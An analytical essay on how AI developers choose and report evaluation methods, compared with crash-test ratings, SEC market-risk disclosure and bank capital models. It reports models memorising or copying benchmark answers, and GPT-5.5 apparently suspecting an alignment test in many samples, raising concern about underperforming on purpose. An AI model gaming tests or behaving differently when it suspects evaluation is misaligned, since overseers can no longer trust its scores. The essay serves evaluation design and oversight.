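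Published policies give outsiders little protection against this. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It also accepts that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

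Developers could make tailored tests harder to manipulate by committing to a plan before they see any results. Gringras did this and published a table of later changes. One change corrected a serious mistake in which the questions registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to measure factual knowledge about AI. Gringras added a new set and kept the old one as a control. Readers can judge whether that change was reasonable because they can see the original plan.

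The conditions of a test should also follow from a written account of how harm could occur. The Frontier Model Forum recommends detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques and the likely damage. An outsider could then ask why a developer had described a skilled criminal group but tested its product only against beginners. In its early guidance, the Forum also recommends testing both intended use and deliberate abuse, so a developer could not justify leaving out attackers on the grounds that its product was for schools.

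A developer could also publish results for the bare model and the finished product side by side, which would show how much its safety argument depended on the safeguards. But the developer would still be judging its own evidence. Anthropic argues that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must provide safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough.

After release, a developer can also check its test against records of real use. If the chatbot company assumed ten-minute conversations but a fifth of those in its logs lasted more than two hours, it would need to change its test. This check works only if the developer can see how people use the system, which it may never be able to do once it has published the weights.

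## The argument for one fixed method and the objections to it

A developer that tailors its tests also sets its own examination. The most direct remedy is to make every developer sit the same one. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Readers compare published figures, whether or not the figures are comparable.
2. A developer that chooses its own method can choose one that flatters its system.
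3. Readers cannot correct the figures for differences in method.
4. Some common method measures the risk adequately for every system.

If all four claims are true, developers should use that common method in their reports. If only the last is false, letting developers choose their own methods still misleads readers, but a single prescribed test might mislead them in a different way.

### How well each premise holds

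Readers compare figures that they shouldn't. Many journalists compared GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score with one that GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved in a different harness. Car buyers have the same trouble with crash-test stars, even when the ratings are dated. Drive's *Five-star safety ratings at risk for Mitsubishi Triton, Nissan Navara, Toyota Prado* quotes the head of Australia's crash-test body, who feared "inappropriate comparisons between vehicles" rated under different protocols. The body decided that every rating would expire after six years. Expiry helps only if people notice it, and The Car Expert's *How to understand Euro NCAP car safety ratings* criticises motoring journalists for rarely updating their articles when a rating lapses.

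The wide range of attack success rates in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 also shows that a developer could choose a flattering method. No outsider has shown that a developer picked a setting for the score it gave, but the premise is only that one could. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score is flattering, and a developer can get one by putting less work into the harness.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) contains good evidence that readers cannot correct for method. METR moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had written itself, to Inspect, a widely used system from UK AISI. To see what the move alone would do, it ran five models on the same tasks in both:

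| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon in Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

No single conversion factor fits these changes. Much of the change is probably noise, and METR found a statistically significant difference in task scores only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. But a reader with only the Vivaria figures could not have calculated the others, and METR had to rerun the models to get them. Two developers' reports usually differ in much more than this. The premise is slightly too strong, since a reader who has the result of every run can recalculate some scores under a different rule, but few reports include all those results.

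The weakest premise is that one method measures the risk adequately for every system. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and there are several. A shared harness can hide a system's full capabilities, and testing a model without its filters overstates the danger of a well-filtered product. Even MLCommons, which develops common tests, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that no single safety metric satisfies everyone for all uses. It contrasted an adult who asks for financial advice with a child who wants help writing a story.

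The narrower claim that a common method can be adequate for one well-defined question is easier to defend. OpenAI warns that shared harnesses can understate ability, yet it considers METR's time horizon a suitable use of a fixed setup. METR applies the same tasks, scoring, curve-fitting and small set of harnesses to all the models it reports together. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families, and each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail. This setup is adequate for measuring how long a software task a model can complete, but it was never meant to show whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

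### Third-party tests and the crash-test precedent

A 2026 proposal avoids much of this weakness by allowing for two results. Outside organisations would use a standard setup to run the tests that appear in system cards. If a developer wanted its own harness or tools used, the tester would run the tests with those too and report both results. The developer would submit its model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted, and the tester would commit to publishing the results at launch. Until such testers exist, developers would agree on shared settings for public benchmarks and publish a joint report covering current and retired models.

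ARC Prize already does something similar with its two harnesses. But OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra used the higher score, so reporting two figures does not stop a company from advertising the one it prefers.

The proposal also lets a developer leave out tests it expects to do badly on, because the developer says which tests it wants. A week is not long either, since METR has taken longer than that just to tune harnesses. METR warns that its limited capacity may lead it to measure a model some time after release or not at all.

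The precedent is Euro NCAP, a voluntary programme that has crash-tested new European cars by a common protocol since 1997. Supporters of the proposal say that carmakers attacked the programme and claimed no car could earn the top rating, and that a Volvo earned it five months later. The European Commission largely confirms this account, saying that manufacturers were very hostile at first and called the criteria too severe for any car to earn four stars for occupant protection. From July 1997, a steady stream of cars earned four stars.

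The European Union backs Euro NCAP, so the Commission is not a neutral source. But What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* gives a similar account from Matthew Avery, who has been involved with the programme from the start and remembers manufacturers calling the tests unfair. Euro NCAP (1997) reports that the Volvo S40 was the only one of 13 family cars to earn four stars. The supporters' version needs qualifying, because the dispute was about four stars, and no car earned five until the Renault Laguna in June 2001.

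The Commission reports that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. A common AI safety test would need similar evidence that systems with better scores do less harm.

Some of Euro NCAP's rules would also suit AI. Its *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol* lets any third party that pays for the test nominate a car that is on sale, so a manufacturer cannot avoid a rating by declining to take part. The 2019 edition also bars a manufacturer from cancelling a test it has formally agreed to sponsor. Similar rules would stop AI developers from leaving out unwelcome tests. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Ratings* (2016) allowed a car to have a base rating and an optional second rating with a safety pack, which is the closest parallel to reporting results from a standard setup beside those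 from the company's own.

Even Euro NCAP's ratings can be compared only within limits. The programme tells buyers to compare only vehicles of similar size and mass. Its criteria also become stricter every three years, so the Alfa Romeo Giulietta earned five stars in 2010 but three when retested in 2017. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating* (2025) fixes every protocol for three years at a time. A rating stays valid for the rest of the three-year period in which the car was tested and for the next two periods, or six to nine years in total.

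The analogy is weaker in other respects. Cars face much the same physical dangers wherever people drive them, while the dangers of an AI system vary with its use. And few AI tests stay useful for three years.

### When tests prove faulty or too easy

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that all three leading developers once reported, after 18 months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or programmer.

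In 49 of the 82, the automated checks required details that the task description had not specified. One task failed any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In another 26, the checks tested features that the description had left out. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full test, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room for a real improvement to show.

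OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes another audit, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

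Even by OpenAI's lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken ones. Some tasks had checks too weak to catch an incomplete repair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models cheated by copying the answers from the projects' recorded history of changes.

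Uniform conditions do not protect against such faults. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, had adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that CAIS ran every model in a uniform setup to make the comparison fair. The results were consistent, but about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Developers' own tests aren't necessarily better. A private test may have just as many faults, with no outsiders to find them. At least two teams checked SWE-bench Pro because so many people relied on it. The objection shows that a common test needs an owner who keeps auditing and repairing it.

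METR has shown how to make such repairs without losing the comparison with older models. In its January 2026 revision, it updated or removed 68 tasks, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It then re-ran some of the older models on the new suite. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

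Re-running the models also showed how the revision affected the results. Since 2023, time horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. METR could report that its estimate of progress had changed because the test had changed, which would have been very hard to see if it had tested only new models on the new tasks.

This works better against faulty tests than against tests that become too easy for models. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". Developers also retire old models, so a common method would probably have to oblige them to keep those models available to testers. Independent testers also change their methods. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that the research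 group runs 484 of the 500 tasks, seven more than OpenAI did, and significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026.

### When models know the test

A fixed test gives developers a fixed target. This was largely a benefit for cars, because manufacturers came to treat five stars as the goal for new cars, and a car that protects its occupants better in a realistic crash test is likely to protect them better on the road. An AI model, however, can score well on a benchmark by memorising the answers, which does not make it better at anything else.

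OpenAI looked for such memorisation in SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reproduce them. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task description did not mention.

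OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it used its own model to test its rivals, but it found the problem in its own models first. It also used a second model to check that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. The exposure may have been accidental, because the tasks come from public code that many developers use for training, but it inflates the score either way.

Even a model that has never seen a test may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its abilities. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, so there was little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in control versions. Anthropic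 had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5.2. If a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves with ordinary users.

The usual reply is to keep the tasks private and replace them regularly. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or new tasks where they can, and to check whether a model can recite details of a task before solving it. This should work fairly well against memorisation. However, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can see every private question a tester sends, and would have to promise not to use those questions.

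Outsiders could not have audited SWE-bench Pro if all its tasks had been private. Replacing tasks also changes the test, so the tester must re-run old models each time or carry some tasks over from one edition to the next. Neither keeping tasks private nor replacing them does much to stop models from recognizing a test, because a model can detect that a situation looks artificial without having encountered it before. To address this, testers would have to make their tasks more like ordinary use, which differs from product to product, so the common test would have to borrow from tailored ones.

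### When everyone misses the same danger

Suppose a new kind of danger exists in every developer's model, and each reasonable test has a 50% chance of revealing it. If five developers independently design their own tests, the chance that at least one finds the danger is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If all five run the same test, the chance is 50%. Real tests would not be fully independent, because the people who design them read the same papers and move between the same companies. But some variety still helps, provided that whoever finds the danger tells the others.

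Supporters of a common method reply that developers could add tailored tests to it, which would restore much of the variety. The history of car safety gives some reason to doubt that anyone would act on the additional results. Euro NCAP published ratings for pedestrian protection as well as occupant protection. Occupant ratings improved, but manufacturers did little to protect pedestrians. The European Commission found that only one car had earned four stars for pedestrian protection and fewer than 7% had earned three. The Commission expected improvement only once new legislation came into force.

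A single overall grade could make this worse. MLCommons planned to put one at the top of its reports, followed by grades for each type of hazard and then detailed results. A reader who read only the overall grade would not see if a good score for violent crime had offset a poor one for child abuse.

### Linking different tests on one scale

Statistics may offer a way to compare models that have not all taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, and place both on one scale. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the study. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is:

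score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* × (*C_m* − *D_b*))

*C_m* is the model's capability and *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty. If they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α_*b* determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In a small invented example, both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Only Model Q has taken both:

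| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

Model P's 50% on the easy test means its capability equals that test's difficulty, which is 0. Model Q's 88% on the same test puts its capability at 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. Q scored 27% on the hard test, and σ(−1) is 0.27, so that test's difficulty must be one unit above Q's capability, at 3. Model R's 73% on the hard test puts its capability one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The formula then predicts the two missing scores, 98% for R on the easy test and 5% for P on the hard one.

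Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, finding the values that best fitted the scores overall. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. On their scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude Opus 4 has 2.26 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability values accounted for about 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with 75% for scores on one well-known science benchmark. Scores on SWE-bench Verified alone predicted the time horizons worse than guessing the average would have.

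Linking does not remove differences in method, though. Many of the scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. In the example, suppose that Q scored 27% on the hard test only because its harness was poor, and would have scored 50% with a better one. With the better harness, the test's estimated difficulty would be 2 instead of 3, and R's estimated capability would fall from 4 to 3, although R and its score had not changed.

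### Why linking may fail for safety

The formula also gives each model only one capability number. If the slopes are positive, a model that beats another on one benchmark should beat it on all of them, apart from noise. This is roughly true of general ability, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Researchers have not settled how far one number is enough. *One Capability or Many?* found that structural and predictive tests gave conflicting results for economic benchmarks.

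Safety scores seem much less likely to rise and fall together. A model that refuses every request will score perfectly on tests with harmful requests and fail tests with harmless ones. Even on sycophancy alone, Gringras found that the ranking of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 reversed when the question format changed, so a single score for each model could not reproduce both rankings.

The formula can give a misleading prediction when the two tests measure different things. Suppose the easy test in the table measured refusals of harmful requests and the hard one measured resistance to hidden instructions. The formula would still predict that Model R refuses 98% of harmful requests, even though nobody had tested it on any. R might have excellent defences against hidden instructions but no training to refuse harmful requests.

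Linking is more promising for several tests of one dangerous capability, such as hacking, where models that do well on one test probably tend to do well on the others. Some models still have to take more than one of the tests, because only their results can connect the tests' scales. Linking would not work if each developer ran only its own private tests.

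## Letting firms choose a method: the United States rule on market risk

A regulator can limit the choice of methods without imposing a single one. In 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which decides what listed companies in the United States must tell investors, did this for market risk, the risk of losing money because interest rates, exchange rates or other prices change. Its rule, Item 305 of Regulation S-K, offers companies three methods. The first is a table of the company's holdings and debts with their terms. The second is a sensitivity analysis, which gives the loss that would follow from a stated hypothetical change in prices or rates. The third is value at risk (VaR), the loss that the company should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period.

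### Why the SEC required figures but not one method

The rule followed rapid growth in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or oil. *Disclosure of Accounting Policies for Derivative Financial Instruments and Derivative Commodity Instruments* (1997), the SEC release containing the final rule, puts the sums these contracts referred to at $7.1 trillion in 1989 and $69.6 trillion in 1995, though the amounts at risk were often much smaller. Some companies had made large, unexpected losses.

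American accounting rules already encouraged companies to publish figures on market risk and suggested five ways to do it. But SEC staff reviewed the annual reports of about 500 companies and found that many published no such figures, so the SEC made them compulsory.

The SEC left the method open for several reasons. According to its proposal in the Federal Register (1996), ways of managing risk were still developing and none was dominant in practice. Companies also differed, since market risk is one of the main dangers for a bank but may matter little to a manufacturer with a few loans. Choice also kept costs down, because a company that already used VaR or sensitivity analysis could publish the results cheaply, and one that used neither could fill in a table, mostly from information it already had. The SEC estimated the total cost at $40 million, based on 80 hours' work at $100 an hour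 for each of about 5,000 companies. It admitted that flexibility was "likely to reduce the comparability of disclosures", but thought flexibility was necessary while practice developed.

The final rule gave companies even more freedom than the proposal. The SEC had proposed that each company use one method throughout. Commenters objected that a company might use VaR to manage the assets it trades and sensitivity analysis for everything else. The SEC therefore let companies choose a method for each type of risk, separately for trading and other holdings. With four types of risk and two groups of holdings, one company could make up to eight choices.

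Some commenters wanted to let companies report by whatever method their managers used. The SEC refused because investors might then find the risk hard to assess. Other commenters wanted fewer methods, to make reports easier to compare. The SEC presented its short list as a balance between the two positions.

### The same bonds reported three ways

Suppose three companies each hold $100 million of bonds that pay 5% a year, and market interest rates are also 5%. If rates rise, new bonds pay more, so these bonds lose about 4% of their value for each percentage point.

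The first company publishes a sensitivity analysis for a half-point rise. It reports a loss of $100 million × 4% × 0.5, or $2 million.

The other two publish VaR, so they also need an estimate of how much rates usually move. Suppose that daily changes have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, of 0.05 points. The standard deviation of the bonds' value is then $100 million × 4% × 0.05, or $0.2 million a day. If the changes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the loss will stay below 1.645 standard deviations on 95% of days and below 2.326 on 99%. If each day's change is also independent of the last, some rises and falls cancel out over ten days, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of about 3.16 (the square root of ten) instead of ten.

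| Method | Calculation | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to a half-point rise | $100 million × 4% × 0.5 | $2 million |
| One-day VaR at 95% | 1.645 × $0.2 million | $0.33 million |
| Ten-day VaR at 99% | 2.326 × $0.2 million × √10 | $1.47 million |

The largest figure is about six times the smallest, although the companies hold the same bonds and all calculated correctly. The difference comes from their methods, so an investor could not use these figures to rank the companies by risk.

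The figures are also easy to misread as worst cases. The company with a one-day VaR of $0.33 million should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20, which is 12 or 13 days in a 250-day trading year. On the same assumptions, rates have about a one-in-four chance of ending the year more than half a point higher, and the company would then lose more than the $2 million in the sensitivity analysis.

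Companies can also choose whether to measure a loss in earnings, in cash flows or in the market value of what they hold. If a company keeps fixed-rate bonds until they mature, a rise in rates lowers their market value but not the interest they pay. The company could therefore report a loss of $2 million or none, depending on the measure. The staff guidance in the SEC's *Questions and Answers About the New "Market Risk" Disclosure Rules* (1997) limits this choice. A company cannot report the effect on market value if only the possible loss in earnings or cash flows is large enough to matter to investors. But if several kinds of loss are large enough, it can choose among them.

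### What a reader can work out from the table

The third method, the table, lists the market value of the holdings and the terms that determine future payments, with separate figures for each of the next five years and a total for later years. It does not estimate losses. For the bonds in the example, the table might show that $42 million falls due in year four and $58 million in year five, at an average interest rate of 5%.

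A reader can turn this into a schedule of payments. Each payment's value today is its amount divided by (1 + the interest rate) once for every year until it arrives. The figures below are in millions of dollars, assuming interest is paid once a year.

| Year | Payment | Value today at 5% | Value today at 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
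| 4 | 47.0 | 38.7 | 37.9 |
| 5 | 60.9 | 47.7 | 46.6 |
| Total | 122.9 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

The reader has found the $2 million loss ($1.97 million before rounding) without the company's help. The same schedule gives a loss of $3.90 million for a one-point rise and $7.60 million for a two-point rise. With public data on daily rate changes, the reader can also calculate VaR for any period and probability. An analyst can therefore use one set of assumptions to compare every company that publishes a table.

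The conversion does not work in reverse. A reader cannot tell which bonds a company holds from a VaR of $0.33 million. If the company states its assumptions, a reader can multiply the one-day figure by about 4.47 to get the ten-day figure at 99%, but the result is correct only if changes in rates are normally distributed and independent. To get the effect of a half-point rise in rates, the reader would also need the company's estimate of daily movements.

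Tables may not show that a borrower can repay early, or that a contract produces much larger losses once rates pass a certain level. Companies have to describe such features in words, which are less useful for calculation. A table also shows holdings on only one date, and a trading business may hold very different positions a week later.

Some companies feared that competitors and traders would use detailed tables against them. Partly for this reason, the SEC kept the two summary methods as alternatives. It also let companies using these methods report the average, highest and lowest figures for the year instead of the year-end figure. This protected business secrets, but investors could get the information that was easiest to convert from one method to another only from companies willing to publish it.

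### How the rule limits the choice

Some investors and analysts asked the SEC to set a few standard tests. One suggestion was to assume that interest rates rise by 15% of their current level or by one percentage point, whichever is greater. The SEC thought it too early for uniform assumptions, but it adopted two minimums. Sensitivity analyses should assume a change of at least 10% of current prices or rates, and VaR should use a probability of at least 95%, unless the company has an economic reason to do otherwise. The SEC set no minimum period for VaR, so a company can choose one day or ten.

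The 10% minimum makes figures harder to compare over time. When rates are 5%, the minimum rise is half a point, and the bonds in the example lose $2 million. If rates were 2%, the minimum rise would be 0.2 points, and the bonds would lose $0.8 million at the same 4% per point. The reported risk would fall by 60% because the test had become milder. Under the investors' suggestion, the assumed rise would be one point in both cases, and the loss would be $4 million.

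A 10% change is not always extreme, either. Some companies tell investors that a 10% change in the dollar's value would not materially affect their results, and an index of the dollar's value fell by about 10.8% in the first half of 2025.

Companies must also describe their models and main assumptions so that readers can judge how much the results depend on them. They have an incentive to do so, because meeting the requirements for these figures gives them some legal protection if their estimates turn out to be wrong.

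Other provisions make it harder to report only the favourable part of a risk. For example, a company may include future sales in its figures but does not have to. If it has protected 60% of its expected German sales against changes in the exchange rate, the SEC staff say it must include all of its expected German sales or none of them. Otherwise it could count only the protected sales.

Companies must also explain what their figures omit. In another of the staff's examples, a company owns corn and has agreed to sell half of it later at a fixed price. The rule covers the agreement but not the corn. If the company has 1,000 tonnes and the price rises by $10 a tonne, the agreement to sell 500 tonnes loses $5,000 while the corn gains $10,000. A report on the agreement alone would make the company appear to lose money when the price rises, although it gains $5,000 overall. The company must either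 include the corn or disclose the omission and explain how it affects the figure's usefulness.

In 1997 the SEC expected to narrow the permitted models and assumptions as standard practices developed, and to reconsider the rule after three years. Item 305 still lets companies choose among the three methods, as shown in CustomsMobile's *Subpart 229.300—Financial Information*, a copy of the regulations from early 2026. The pressure now is to require less disclosure. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, the SEC's chairman asked the public how to avoid compelling companies to disclose immaterial information, with comments due by April 2026. Mondaq's legal commentary *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists Item 305 among the requirements that the review could consider. A regulator that allows a choice of methods as a temporary measure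 may therefore find that choice hard to withdraw later.

### When a company changes its method

Suppose a company reports in its first year that a half-point rise in interest rates would cost it $2 million. The next year it increases its bond holdings from $100 million to $150 million and switches to reporting one-day value at risk (VaR).

| Method | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Old: sensitivity to a half-point rise | $2 million | $3 million |
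| New: one-day VaR at 95% | $0.33 million | $0.49 million |

If the company published only one figure each year, investors would see $2 million and then $0.49 million. The risk would seem to have fallen by three-quarters, although it had risen by half.

Item 305 prevents this by requiring a company that changes its method to explain why and to publish figures that link the two years. The company can recalculate the previous year's figure by the new method, which would give investors the whole bottom row. Or it can report the current year by both methods, alongside the old figure for the previous year, which would give them the top row and the new $0.49 million. Either way, investors learn that the risk rose by half.

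The proposal in the Federal Register had offered only the first option. Many commenters said recalculating old figures would be expensive, and the cost might discourage companies from adopting better methods. The SEC kept the requirement but added the second option.

The rule also covers changes within a method, such as a different definition of loss, if their effect is material. An effect is material if it is large enough to matter to investors. The SEC considers every switch between the three methods material, but the company decides whether a change within a method is, so it could treat an important change as minor.

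### Why it is hard to tell which method works best

Decades of reports don't provide good evidence on which method helps investors most, because companies choose their methods for reasons that also affect the outcomes a researcher would measure, such as how accurately analysts forecast earnings. Banks with large trading businesses already had to calculate VaR for their supervisors, while the SEC expected a simple table to be enough for companies with few or simple holdings.

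An invented example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose that analysts' forecasts are off by 10% for banks and 20% for manufacturers, whichever method the companies use:

| Type of company | Number that report VaR | Number that use another method | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| Manufacturers | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The average error is 12% for the companies that report VaR and 18% for the others. In this example, the gap arises because most of the companies that report VaR are banks, and VaR itself has no effect on the error.

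A researcher could remove this error by comparing banks only with banks. It is much harder to adjust for differences that nobody records, such as the skill of a company's risk managers. Skilled managers might choose a more advanced method and also run a company whose earnings are easier to predict.

The timing of the rule allows a fairer test of a different question, whether the new reports helped investors. Banks, and other companies worth more than $2.5 billion, had to comply a year before the rest, so a researcher could compare companies just above that threshold with companies just below it. The comparison would not show which method helped most, because the companies on both sides chose their own. To find that out, a regulator would have to assign methods to companies, or make the same companies report by several methods for a while.

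Research on AI developers would face the same difficulty. If careful developers chose more demanding safety tests, their systems might cause fewer accidents because the developers were careful, even if the tests had no effect.

### When choice informs readers and when it serves the company

Economists who study accounting have long debated whether companies should choose their own methods or follow uniform rules. Supporters of choice argue that a company usually understands its own risks better than a regulator does, so its choice of method can reveal something that a standard figure would not.

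Suppose Company A holds the $100 million of bonds from the earlier example. Company B holds the same bonds but has also sold contracts that will cost it heavily if rates rise by more than one point.

| Rise in rates | Loss for Company A | Loss for Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point | $2 million | $2 million |
| Two points | $8 million | $30 million |

If each company can choose which rise to report, A has a good reason to publish the two-point figure, because that figure distinguishes A from B. B would rather publish the half-point figure. Investors who understand these motives can learn something from the choice itself, and may be suspicious of any company that reports only the half-point figure.

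This reasoning fails if many safe companies also report the milder test, perhaps out of habit or because their software calculates it automatically. B then looks like those safe companies. A rule that made every company report a two-point rise would expose B.

But the same rule would miss Company C, which loses heavily when rates fall. If only C's managers know this, investors will learn of it only if the managers are free to choose a test that shows it and want to do so. Letting companies choose is most useful when risks vary in ways a regulator cannot foresee and companies benefit from revealing them. A uniform test is better when the regulator knows the main danger and companies benefit from hiding it, as B would if it were about to sell new shares.

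A company has less to gain from a misleading choice if readers can later check its figures against events. Item 305 partly allows this, because a company that reports VaR may state on how many days its actual losses exceeded the figure. For a one-day VaR at 95%, about 12 or 13 such days in a year would be normal, while 40 would suggest that the model was badly wrong. However, a company with an embarrassing count can leave it out and instead publish the average, highest and lowest VaR for the year, or the same figures for its actual gains and losses.

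International accounting rules restrict the choice more. IFRS 7, the IASB's standard on disclosures about financial instruments, requires a sensitivity analysis for each type of market risk a company faces. The board preferred this method because it is fairly easy to calculate and understand, and suits companies outside finance as well as banks. A company may instead use VaR or a similar measure, but only if the measure reflects how different prices and rates move together and the company uses it to manage its risks.

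This condition makes it harder to choose a method for appearances. Under Item 305, a company could adopt one-day VaR just because $0.33 million looks better than $2 million. IFRS 7 would let it report VaR only if its managers were already using it, and managers need a figure that helps them anticipate losses.

Even so, IFRS 7 does not guarantee comparable results, because each company decides what change in rates is reasonably possible. Of two companies with identical bonds, one might report a loss of $2 million for a half-point rise and the other a loss of $4 million for a full-point rise. For simple bonds, a reader can double the first figure to get the second. But for Company B, multiplying the half-point figure by four would give a loss of $8 million for a two-point rise, when the true loss is $30 million.

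### What AI developers could borrow

The rule on changes of method would suit AI safety reports well. For example, when OpenAI moved to the harder format of SecureBio's virology test, a similar rule would have required it to run an old model in the new format or a new model in the old one.

The SEC's second option is especially useful for AI, because developers often withdraw old models. A developer that could no longer run its old model could still test the new one with the old method. It would need to do this only once for each change of method, and could then retire the old test. If the old test was seriously faulty, repeating it would not be worthwhile, but the developer could explain the fault instead.

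An AI version of the rule should give reporters less discretion over which changes matter. A new harness alone can change a score greatly, as Starace found with Claude Opus 4.7. The rule should therefore treat any change to the system version, tasks, harness, budget, number of attempts or judge as important unless the developer can show that it made little difference.

A regulator could also borrow the condition in IFRS 7 and let a developer replace a common test with its own only if the developer had relied on its own test when deciding whether to release the model. This would rule out tests designed only for publication, though a developer could still rely on a weak test.

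The closest equivalent to the SEC's table would be a record of every attempt in a safety test, with the task, the settings, the tokens used and the result. In the earlier example of a developer testing its model on 40 hacking tasks, readers could use such a record to calculate all three scores themselves. They could also find the score at any smaller budget, or count suspected cheating differently.

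These records would allow fewer conversions than a table of bonds does. A reader can calculate what a fixed payment is worth at a new interest rate, but someone would have to run the model again to find out how it would have behaved in a better harness or with ten times the budget.

Developers might also object that full records would reveal private tasks or dangerous information. They could avoid much of this by replacing each task's text with a code number, since readers need only the results to recalculate a score. But if developers could publish a summary instead, as companies can under Item 305, many probably would. To get comparable results, a regulator would have to require the underlying records from every developer and let each choose only which headline figure to add.

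## Banks' own risk models and the standard formula

Item 305 governs what companies tell investors. Bank supervisors have faced the same choice of methods with more at stake, because a bank's risk figure also determines how much capital it must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors do. A bank that is required to hold less capital can lend more with the same money, so it benefits from any method that makes its risks look small.

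The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international minimum for a bank's capital at 8% of its risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, the bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk. Under the Committee's first standard, from 1988, home loans generally had a weight of 50% and loans to companies 100%, so $100 of home loans required $4 of capital and a $100 company loan required $8. But the weight was the same for thriving and struggling companies. Struggling companies pay more interest, so the formula gave banks a reason to prefer lending to them.

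### Why the Committee accepted banks' own models

In 1996 the Basel Committee extended its rules to market risk and let banks replace the standard formula with their own value-at-risk (VaR) models if their supervisors approved. The Committee's discussion paper *The regulatory framework* (2013) explains that the formula might not have captured the risks of large and complex trading portfolios. In 2004 the Committee allowed internal models for loans too.

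Suppose a bank owns $100 million of shares in one carmaker and has bet $100 million against the shares of another. If the two share prices usually move together, a gain on one position will mostly cancel a loss on the other. A crude formula that charges 10% on each position would require $20 million of capital. A model based on past prices might estimate the likely loss at $4 million, which is more accurate as long as the prices keep moving together.

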